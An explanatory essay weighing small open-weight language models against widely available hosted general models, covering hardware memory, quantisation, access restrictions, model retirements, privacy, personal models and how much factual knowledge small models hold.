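# Small open AI models in a world where very capable general models are widely available

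## Why small open models and widely available general ones seem to conflict

A small open AI model can run on an ordinary computer, a phone or a single graphics card, and anyone may download its trained parameters. A general model is a large one meant to handle almost any request, and people usually use it over the internet. Companies still release both. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes a typical pair. On 16 November 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it offers only through its own cloud. On 4 December it published Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has the same architecture and runs on a home computer.

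Developers seem to want small open models, though it is not obvious why when very capable general ones are available through a web request. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a home computer, collected nearly 19,000 likes in under three months on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Likes are easy to give, but no model on the site had gained popularity faster.

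### What size costs

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access charge by the million tokens. A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers, often billions of them, that together determine which token is likely to come next. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text through it and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Training is a large one-off expense, while inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, costs something for every token.

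Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on examples of a particular task. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimates that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours of graphics processor time.

Larger models generally perform better, and researchers have measured how error falls as parameters, training data and computation grow together. They call these curves scaling laws. The price of size is partly memory, because a computer has to hold the weights where its processor can reach them quickly. The space they need is roughly

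memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 27 billion parameters should need about 54 GB of memory. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to running Alibaba's models at home, lists 56 GB for the model of that size. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer bits, which makes a model smaller but somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, the same model needs 16 to 19 GB. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) lists 8 GB of memory in an iPhone 17, 32 GB on a desktop RTX 5090 graphics card, and 64 to 128 GB in the most expensive MacBook Pros.

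Larger models also take more work to run, because for each token the processor has to read every weight it uses. Popular AI (2026), in *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*, gives the memory speed of one Nvidia workstation card as 1,344 GB a second. At that speed, the card can read 17 GB of weights about 79 times a second, which limits one user to roughly 80 tokens a second unless the software guesses several tokens ahead. Doubling the size of the weights would halve that limit. Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model involves a tenth to a thirtieth of the delay, energy and arithmetic of serving one with 70 to 175 billion, which is close to the ratio of their sizes.

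Developers can avoid part of this work with a design called mixture of experts. They divide most of the parameters into blocks called experts, and the model picks a few of them for each token. Faisal reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B sends each token through 8 of its 256 experts plus one that every token shares, so about 3.8 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active at a time. According to Thunder Compute, which rents out graphics processors, speed and computation per token depend on the active parameters, but the memory needed depends on the total.

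### How small is small

Belcak and colleagues want small models to do most of the routine work inside AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. They define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical, and they call every other language model large. In 2025 they were comfortable counting most models under 10 billion parameters as small, but they left that number out of the definition because the threshold will change as hardware improves.

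Writers who set a numerical limit for "small" differ by up to a factor of ten. Sood and Savelka found studies with upper limits from 5 billion to about 30 billion parameters, and proposed calling models under 3 billion "tiny". *Less Is More* (2026), a paper about building a model into a mobile app, sets the limit for "small" at 3 billion. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (Shirali, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no universal threshold exists.

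Some of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about compression. Sood and Savelka arrive at 3 billion parameters by assuming 16 bits per weight, at which a 4-billion-parameter model would fill the memory of an 8 GB phone. At 4 bits per weight, a 12-billion-parameter model would take the same space as their 3-billion-parameter one. The choice of device matters as much. Popular AI reports that Qwen3.8-27B, compressed to 4 bits, runs on an RTX 3090, an older graphics card with 24 GB of memory. That model is nearly three times the size of the 2025 rule of thumb and would not fit on any phone, but it is still small because one person can run it on one ordinary machine.

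### Small and open are separate properties

A model has open weights if anyone may download and run its parameters, even if its developer doesn't release the training data or code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through its own service or products.

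Size and openness vary independently, which gives four kinds of model:

| | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Qwen4-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | Apple's on-device model |
| **Large** | Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) |

Apple's model, which Sood and Savelka cite as a leading case of on-device use, runs on the owner's phone, but Apple does not release it for others to download and alter. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (*35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发*, 2026). Alibaba has models in two opposite corners of the grid, so openness is a choice a company makes for each model.

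Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is open but not small. Anyone may download its trillion parameters, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that even the quantised version needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 processors, which are built for data centres. Even extreme compression does not yet make the largest open models fit on a laptop. Unsloth compresses the open 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 from 4.9 terabytes to 397 GB, which is still three times the memory of the best-equipped laptop in Sood and Savelka's table.

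Mixture-of-experts models are harder to classify as small or large. Mistral Small 4 has 6 billion active parameters, fewer than many models generally considered small, but 119 billion in total, and Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) lists data-centre servers as the minimum equipment. It is therefore a large model despite its name, but only narrowly. Thunder Compute gives a size of 60 to 75 GB for versions that volunteers have compressed to 4 bits, which a 128 GB laptop could hold. If such laptops became ordinary, the model would count as small.

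Qwen4-35B-A3B falls on the other side of the line because a compressed copy runs in 18 GB. It is easier to settle where the model runs than how many parameters it has. Faisal mentions a further 20.5 billion parameters that store information about short runs of tokens, which would bring the total to about 55 billion.

Laboratories also sell cheaper closed models beside their flagships, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Luna may well have few parameters, but OpenAI does not publish the count, and nobody outside the company can run the model on their own machine, so it belongs with the inexpensive general models. Such models are close rivals to small open ones. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 智东西 gives Luna 28 points, Mistral Large 4 26 and Qwen4-35B-A3B 25.

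### The objection

With the terms settled, the doubt about small open models can take the form of an argument:

1. A general model does whatever a small one does, at least as well.
2. Anyone can use a general model.
3. A general model is cheap enough that the price difference does not matter.

Therefore nobody needs small open models.

Belcak and colleagues reject the claim that a large model will outperform a small one of the same generation on any language task, however narrow, but they present the case for it fairly. Scaling laws predict this result, and experiments on writing, translation and reasoning support it, including some in which the small models had been trained specifically for the task. Some researchers also think that large models have a "semantic hub", a shared internal store of meaning that links languages and subjects and that small models have no room for. If they are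 right, a large model's breadth helps even on narrow tasks.

People who build products report similar results. According to *Less Is More*, a hosted general model asked for output in JSON, a strict data format that other programs can read, nearly always returns it, while a small model may translate the field names or stop halfway through. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that closed models are still better at most things, based on conversations with businesses that try to build on open ones. He expects the gap to grow as laboratories train on work in fields such as law and health care, where the relevant data are not on the public web. Mozilla's comparison puts the best model that fits on one graphics processor 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

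The claim about quality is also modest, since the general model only has to match the small one. A small model that does an easy job perfectly is not a counterexample, because the general model does the job perfectly too.

Using a general model requires only an internet connection and an account, whereas people who run a model themselves need a suitable machine and the right software, and must keep both working. When Mozilla asked 1,411 developers what made open models difficult to use, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 24% maintenance, and 23% the complexity of deployment. Lambert observes that most people choose the cheap hosted service even when the weights are free to download. Large open models such as Mistral Large 4 strengthen the case against small ones, because companies other than the developer can host them, so users need not depend on one laboratory for access.

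The claim about price rests on how steeply prices have fallen. By Mozilla's count, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. At such prices, even a large ratio between two models' prices comes to little money. Mistral charges $0.60 per million output tokens for Small 4 and, according to its *Mistral Large 4* page, $2.10 for its trillion-parameter model. A 500-token reply costs about 0.03 cents on the smaller model and 0.1 cents on the larger. Someone who asked for fifty such replies a day would save about $14 a year on output by choosing the smaller one.

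Running a private copy might not save money. A general service pools requests from many customers and keeps its processors busy, whereas a specialised model with one owner may sit idle most of the day. That owner also pays for setup and for the staff who maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to their position and say that the outcome depends heavily on the case.

The objection holds only if its three premises are true of the same general model. The claim about quality is easiest to defend for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, but frontier models are expensive. 凤凰网 gives the list price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as $50 per million output tokens, against $4.40 for the open GLM-5.2. The claim about price is easy to defend for Mistral Large 4, but that model scores only one point more than Qwen4-35B-A3B. The best reply from the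 objection's defenders is that prices keep falling, so the quality of today's frontier will soon be cheap. The dispute then becomes whether users will by that time want something even better.

Each premise also has to hold for every use. The conclusion would fail wherever a small model did the job better, some people could not send their requests to a general model, or a task used so many tokens that the price difference grew large. The two kinds of model could then exist side by side.

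Small open models need numerous or valuable uses, because somebody must pay to train them. Lambert thinks very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models of any size. If there were only a few odd exceptions to the objection, it would still hold in practice, because nobody would keep making models for them.

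## What access to a general model gives, and what owning a small one gives

"Anyone can use a general model" can mean that sellers will accept anyone as a customer, that anyone can afford as much use as they need, that customers can keep and change a model, or that nobody can take it away from them. The objection to small models holds only if the first two are true, and for some uses only if all four are.

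### Who may use a general model

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not sell them in some countries, including China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it extended the ban to organisations more than half owned by companies from those countries, even if they operate elsewhere. Its main reasons were that authoritarian governments can force companies to hand over data and that the companies could use Claude's answers to train rival models.

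Ordinary users have also lost accounts. Anthropic updated its rules on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collects reports from people whose accounts closed after they showed a Chinese passport, and from others who kept theirs. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) includes similar complaints from holders of Russian documents. All these reports come from the users themselves. According to EconoTimes, the rules depend on where a person lives and who owns a company, so a passport alone may not explain the closures.

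Most of these people can still use a general model, such as Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba sells from its own cloud. The objection holds as long as everyone can use some general model, so regional bans by one company do little to weaken it.

Restrictions on the most capable models matter more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic began its restricted programme in April 2026 with about 50 partners and later announced about 150 more.

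The US government has also delayed releases. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and only about 20 government-approved companies could use it at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limit covered all three versions, including Luna, the cheapest. The government allowed a wide release in July after more testing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

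AI companies keep some of their models private. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes "Model 2", which Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and generating data, and which the company does not plan to release. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that in 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the most prestigious mathematics competition, and that the company intended to keep it private for months.

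No small open model can replace Mythos or Model 2, so these restrictions are not a direct reason to want one. They do weaken the claim about quality, because the comparison that matters to most people is between a small model and the general model they can use, which is somewhat less capable than the best one.

### Paying for heavy use

Fifty short replies a day cost almost nothing, but agents that write software use far more tokens. Uber encouraged its staff to use AI tools as much as possible and ranked its engineers by how much they used them. The company spent its AI budget for the year within the first few months (Fortune, 2026). It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, that would buy at most 37.5 million output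 tokens, and fewer in practice because Anthropic also charges for the text the model reads.

Uber pays up to $18,000 a year per employee for a single tool, so it still has access to general models. Its trouble came from how much it used them, and its chief technology officer later said it had lowered its cost per token. But most employers could not pay anything close to Uber's limit. Whether a small model would do the same work for less depends on how often someone has to redo its answers.

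### Keeping a model and changing it

Companies that sell access to closed models regularly withdraw old versions. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but gave only three for its remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice. According to its *Model deprecations*, it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name, and requests to the model now fail.

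Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It admits that users then have to move to a different model and that researchers can no longer repeat or extend their earlier comparisons. The company keeps the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point.

When a provider retires a model, the replacement it recommends is usually more capable, so most customers gain. The change hurts people who depend on exactly how the old model behaved, such as a scientist halfway through a study or a company that has tested its software against one version. Some users also become attached to a model. OpenAI's customers campaigned to keep GPT-4o, which the company removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the campaign was a warning sign, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. On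 that view, being able to keep a model forever is not always good for users.

Whisper, OpenAI's model for turning speech into text, shows the difference between renting a model and owning one. OpenAI will shut down its hosted version, whisper-1, on 26 February 2027. But it also published the weights in 2022, and the model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Anyone who has downloaded it can keep using the same version for as long as they have a machine that runs it.

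Sellers also decide how far customers can alter a model. OpenAI used to let any developer fine-tune some of its models through a self-service system. It closed the system to new users in May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from existing users on 6 January 2027. A fine-tuned model lasts only as long as its base model, so a company that fine-tuned GPT-4o mini will lose its version when OpenAI shuts down the original on 14 January 2027. By then, the company will no longer be able to train a replacement on the same system.

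Providers can also remove smaller controls. Anthropic no longer lets customers adjust the temperature of its newer models, a setting that makes answers more or less random. The owner of an open-weight model can change such settings, retrain the model, or keep it unchanged.

### Losing access without warning

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. It said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

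The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, but Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company replied that the method had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the order 18 days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed.

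Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors kept working, so for most customers the order probably meant eighteen days with a slightly weaker model. But they had no notice and no say, and a business that had built a product around Fable 5 had to adapt it that evening. A small model on the business's own computer would have kept running. It could not have done all of Fable 5's work, so in such a case it is useful as a backup.

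Governments can restrict open models too. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could stop companies from publishing new weights, but removing copies already on people's own machines would be much harder.

### Private and offline work

Some work cannot go through an outside company. Military and intelligence agencies keep classified material on networks with no link to the internet. A hospital or law firm may have promised patients or clients that their records will stay in the building. Others could send their data out under a suitable contract, but the terms can change. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026), this applied even to customers who had agreements under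 which Anthropic stored nothing. They could keep that protection only by using a different model.

A hosted model also requires an internet connection. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* counts poor internet infrastructure among the main barriers to AI use in low- and middle-income countries. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the whole model is on the phone. A frontier model might well diagnose the leaf more accurately, but a farmer without a signal would have to take the photo home or to the nearest town to use it.

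Mozilla's other example is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. It uses a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. A general model may eventually understand spoken Māori better than the broadcaster's does, but each use would send the community's speech to a company abroad. Full openness would not suit the broadcaster either, because letting everyone download the recordings would weaken its control over them.

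Both projects built narrow models. The cassava model recognises diseases and the New Zealand models process speech, but none of them could hold a general conversation. The projects are good evidence that people need small models they can own, but weaker evidence that they need small general-purpose chatbots.

### Raffel's argument for personal models

The AI researcher Colin Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, makes a broader case, in which ordinary office workers would also be better off with a small model of their own. (Raffel's essay has the date June 2025 but cites pages from April 2026.)

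Raffel starts with how AI companies might earn back their investment. One way is to capture a share of what employers now pay in wages. Many employers would accept somewhat worse work from AI if it were much faster and cheaper. Customers would depend on a provider that can withdraw models and that hides much of how they work, including their reasoning and how they use records of past conversations.

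If people ran open models on their own machines, they would get back control over the model and could see more of what it does. Raffel also thinks electricity demand would be spread more widely, which might make it easier to meet with clean energy. But none of this would protect anyone's job, because an employer can replace a worker with a cheap local model just as easily as with a hosted one.

Colin Raffel proposes a model for each person. A "Colin model" would be fine-tuned on Raffel's work and preferences to match Raffel's writing style and tastes. An employer who wanted that model would have to hire Raffel, so the technology would make each worker more valuable instead of less.

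The plan only needs models that are good enough. Raffel points to Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which runs at a useful speed on a recent MacBook Pro and scores around the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic has now retired Sonnet 4.5, while the Qwen model is still available.

The weakest step is the claim that an employer could get the model only through the worker. Employers usually hold years of their employees' emails, documents and code, and could train an imitation on those. They could also write into the contract that any model trained at work belongs to the company. Raffel says that personal models would need protection against theft, but such a clause would be legal in many places, and no technical safeguard would stop it. Personal models would raise workers' bargaining power only if workers had the rights to them, by law or through a union.

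It is also uncertain whether personalisation requires owning a model. Hosted services already summarise a user's past conversations and refer to them later. Raffel expects fine-tuning a local model to work considerably better, but offers no experiment comparing the two.

Raffel also acknowledges other difficulties. Most people still find it hard to choose a model, a level of compression and the software to run it. Criminals can remove the safety training from an open model far more easily than they can defeat the safeguards on a hosted one, and Raffel would respond by making the removal too expensive to be worthwhile. Open models also depend on rich companies that may stop giving them away, a worry Artzi (2026) shares in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, thinks open models could slow the loss of privacy and autonomy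 because they can more easily run on people's own devices. But somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity to train a model, whereas volunteers can write open-source software with little more than their time.

### Large open models and contracts as alternatives

The owner of a large open model also gets every benefit of open weights. A company that has downloaded Mistral Large 4 can keep using it indefinitely, retrain it, and keep its data to itself. A company without servers can rent them, and can change hosts if it has to. So control is not obviously a reason to want a *small* model.

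Running a large open model requires expensive equipment, such as the four data-centre processors that Mistral Large 4 needs. Carruthers (2026), in *Smaller models are the future of AI sovereignty*, adds the costs of skilled staff, security, testing and monitoring, and warns against assuming that anyone who can download a model's weights can put it to use. A bank can afford all this, but a village clinic, a freelance translator or a local radio station usually can't. They could rent servers instead, but that again means sending data to another company.

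A contract with a vendor is a serious alternative to owning a model for organisations whose main concern is confidentiality. Mozilla finds that closed services have an advantage here because they come with security audits, compliance with American health-privacy law and an option to store no data. When it asked developers about the challenges of using open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance. An organisation that runs its own model has to prove to its regulators that the system is safe, whereas a vendor would do much of that work. Regulated industries do buy hosted AI. For example, the Indian company TCS, in partnership with Anthropic, will build products on Claude for banks, health care and government.

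Contracts can also help with withdrawn models, since OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps an old version running after its shutdown date. But large customers can negotiate such terms more easily than individuals can, and no contract with Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running on 13 June.

| What the user wants | Closed general model | Large open model on rented servers | Large open model on own servers | Small open model on own device |
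|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data stay in-house | By contract only | By contract only | Yes | Yes |
| One version for good | Rarely | Yes, while a host will run it | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom to retrain | Where the seller allows it | Yes, at high cost | Yes, at high cost | Yes, at low cost |
| Use without a connection | No | No | Inside the building | Anywhere |
| Equipment to buy | None beyond a connected device | None beyond a connected device | Data-centre processors | A phone, computer or graphics card |

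Only a small model can provide AI on a portable device without a connection, like the cassava farmers' phones. People without data-centre equipment also need one to keep their data entirely to themselves. An organisation with the money for a server has less reason to choose a small model. By Mozilla's count, the best open model that runs on a single server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, less than half the gap for the best one that runs on a single graphics processor.

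The people with the most to gain from a small model therefore tend to be those with the least money and technical help, and the lack of help may matter more. Mozilla found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and that larger companies do no better with them than smaller ones. It attributes this to poor tools rather than tight budgets. The cassava farmers avoid the problem because somebody else chose the model and put it on the phone for them.

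## How much capability fits in a small model

Owning a model is of little use if it cannot do the job. The model on the cassava farmers' phones only has to recognise the diseases of one plant, but somebody who runs a chatbot or a coding assistant at home usually wants a model nearly as capable as the ones they could rent.

Small models have improved quickly without growing. The research group Epoch AI collected test scores for models that fit on one gaming graphics card, including several with about 32 billion parameters. One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, consists of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and guessing would score 25%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% in September 2024. Qwen3 32B scored 67% in April 2025, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% that July.

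### Why the same size buys more each year

Part of the improvement comes from cleaner training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people mixed with useless text. When seven-eighths of the text was junk, a model stored only a twentieth as much of the useful material as it did without junk. Putting a label in front of each useful passage, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, raised that to half.

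Longer training also helps. The same kind of model stored twice as much when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training as when it appeared 100 times. A fixed amount of computation can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer. The smaller model needs less computation for every token at inference, so if many people are going to run it, it often makes sense to train it far longer than its size would suggest.

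In reasoning training, developers have a model write out its working on problems with checkable answers and reward it when the answer is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on working written by its much larger R1, a form of distillation. The distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, 15 points above Qwen2.5 32B.

Some of that gain comes from extra computation at inference, since a reasoning model writes many more tokens for each answer. Artificial Analysis reports in *Qwen3.8 27B* that the model wrote 160 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index tests, compared with a median of 43 million for open models of similar size.

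### Fitting 30 billion parameters on one card

Lower precision has also brought larger models within reach of home computers. A model with 30 billion parameters needs

30 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 60 GB

at the precision developers usually publish, and

30 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 15 GB

after compression to 4 bits. The first figure is nearly twice the memory of an RTX 5090, the best gaming card in Epoch AI's study, and the second is less than half of it.

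The card also has to hold a cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far, and working space for the software. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a cache covering 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software. It also counts slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, because compressed files keep some weights at higher precision. On those assumptions, the 30-billion-parameter model needs about 25 GB, slightly too much for a 24 GB RTX 4090 but well within the 32 GB of an RTX 5090. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models the two cards can hold have about 28 billion and 40 billion parameters, respectively.

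Reasoning models can use up that margin. Epoch AI notes that some average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache to about 16 GB and the total to 34 GB, too much for either card. Software can shrink the cache, and newer designs need less of it.

Compressing a model below 4 bits per weight reduces its accuracy further. PrismML compressed Qwen3.8-27B to 7.2 GB by limiting most weights to three possible values. In *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, Bartlett (2026) found that this version ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit one but sorted 12 of 47 requests correctly, compared with 19. The test was very small, and the 4-bit version also did badly.

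Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their weights for each token, so they can keep the rest in the computer's main memory, which is slower but cheaper than the graphics card's. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how the company Axel Labs ran a model with 748 billion parameters this way, using one RTX 4090. Even at 4 bits each, the weights take up 374 GB, so the computer needed far more memory than an ordinary one has.

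### How far one graphics card is behind the frontier

Epoch AI's study, from August 2025, estimated how long it takes for the abilities of a frontier model to reach a single consumer card. For each period, the researchers took the best open models under the size limit and the best models of any kind. They drew a trend line through each group's scores and measured the average distance in time between the lines. They did this for four measures:

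| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The measures overlap because the index at the time included both sets of multiple-choice questions. The study also excluded models too large to fit entirely on the card, which disadvantaged designs with few active parameters.

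Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning. Its questions come from thousands of users, which makes them harder to train for than a published exam, and the lag there was nearly twice as long as on the exams. That lag was also shrinking, because small models' ratings rose by 125 points a year and frontier models' by 80.

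Epoch AI concluded in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that any frontier ability would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That is a broad conclusion to draw from four measures, at least two of which have since become too easy. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because the best models were answering nearly every question correctly, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro as retired too.

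Qwen4-35B-A3B is the best current model for a single GPU. 智东西 reports that it has the highest index score of any model under 150 billion parameters. In Alibaba's own comparison, it beat Qwen3.8-27B on 10 of 12 tests and another Qwen model with more than 100 billion parameters on 6.

Its distance from the frontier depends heavily on which version of the index one uses:

| | Version 4.1.1 (early September 2026) | Version 5 (early December 2026) |
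|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Best open model for one card | 52 (Qwen3.8-27B) | 25 (Qwen4-35B-A3B) |
| Gap | 14 | 40 |

24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) gives the September score for Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the newer score. Mozilla's 23-point gap, also from September, may refer to an older single-card model, because Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B only in August.

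Qwen3.8-27B's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 52 to 20 when the index changed in October, although the model did not get worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests and now bases 60% of the index on questions or answers that it keeps private. Epoch AI's warning implies that small models would lose more than others from this change if they had been tuned to the public tests.

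The new tests are also harder in a way that might hurt small models even without any tuning. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, consists of office projects that would take people weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of files. The scores alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Large open models also fell further behind when the index changed, but their gap grew only from 3 points to 12.

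Smaller comparisons show the same difference between published tests and real work. Inkling 2 Mini, an open model with 26 billion parameters from the American company Thinking Machines, beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding tests. But Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) cites an independent test on real coding work that ranked Inkling below Qwen because it read the code but never edited a file.

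### Why facts take up room

A model can calculate a sum, but it can't work out the year a small museum opened, so it has to store the year. Stored information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A year within the last five centuries takes about nine bits, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 possibilities.

Allen-Zhu and Li used their invented people to measure how many bits a parameter can hold. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, all chosen at random from fixed lists. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, the facts about one person come to

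log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits.

The researchers trained models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million of these people, then used each model's recall accuracy to calculate the least information it must hold. After enough training, this minimum was consistently about 2 bits per parameter, or about 23 parameters for each person. The models could use the facts to answer questions as well as recite the biographies.

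At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Other studies have found similar capacities. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.6 bits per parameter, based on hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on growing amounts of data until they could memorise no more. This figure may be higher because it covers anything a model remembers about its training data. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), a model with 55 million parameters could learn a million facts at 80% accuracy, and one with 160 million could learn seven million.

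Compression can reduce this capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing weights at 8 bits lost nothing, but storing them at 4 bits reduced capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. At those rates, a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would hold 21 billion bits of facts, while a 15-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would hold 30 billion in the same 15 GB of memory. They tested only one compression method, on models they had filled with facts, and newer methods may lose less. Even so, someone who mainly wants a model that remembers facts might do better with the smaller model at 8 bits.

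### What small models actually know

If 7 billion parameters have room for Wikipedia, small models retain surprisingly little of it. One reason is that developers train them on the open web, where most useful facts appear rarely and among a lot of junk. Better data might fix this, and small models would then catch up on factual knowledge as they have on science exams.

Small models still tend to know fewer facts than large ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, from things nearly every model knows to the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. The models included 93 open ones with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the share of correct answers. On Li's fitted line, a 30-billion-parameter model would get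 about 48% right and a one-trillion-parameter model about 72%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose size is secret, got 83%.

Newer models were barely better at recalling facts than older models of the same size. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found a gain of 0.13 points a month, which could easily be zero. On GPQA Diamond, the gain at a fixed size was about 2 points a month. Li's explanation is that skills such as reasoning and following instructions can be compressed into fewer parameters because they are general procedures, but arbitrary facts cannot.

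Li weakened the test by removing questions that a smaller model got right and a bigger one got wrong, among six chosen models of increasing size. This removed about 15% of the questions and must have strengthened the link between size and score. But on SimpleQA, a separate test of factual knowledge, scores also rose with size and hardly changed over time, though Li had scores for only ten models.

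Reasoning does not help much with factual questions either. Across 30 models that can answer with or without reasoning first, it raised scores by 2.3 points on average, with no reliable gain on the most obscure questions.

Small models fall behind large ones mostly on rare facts. Every working model in the study did well on the easiest questions, and accuracy rose most steeply with size on questions of medium difficulty. Recall also depends on how often each particular fact appears in the training text. For well-known places and institutions, such as bridges and universities, models recalled names 73% of the time and founding dates only 47%.

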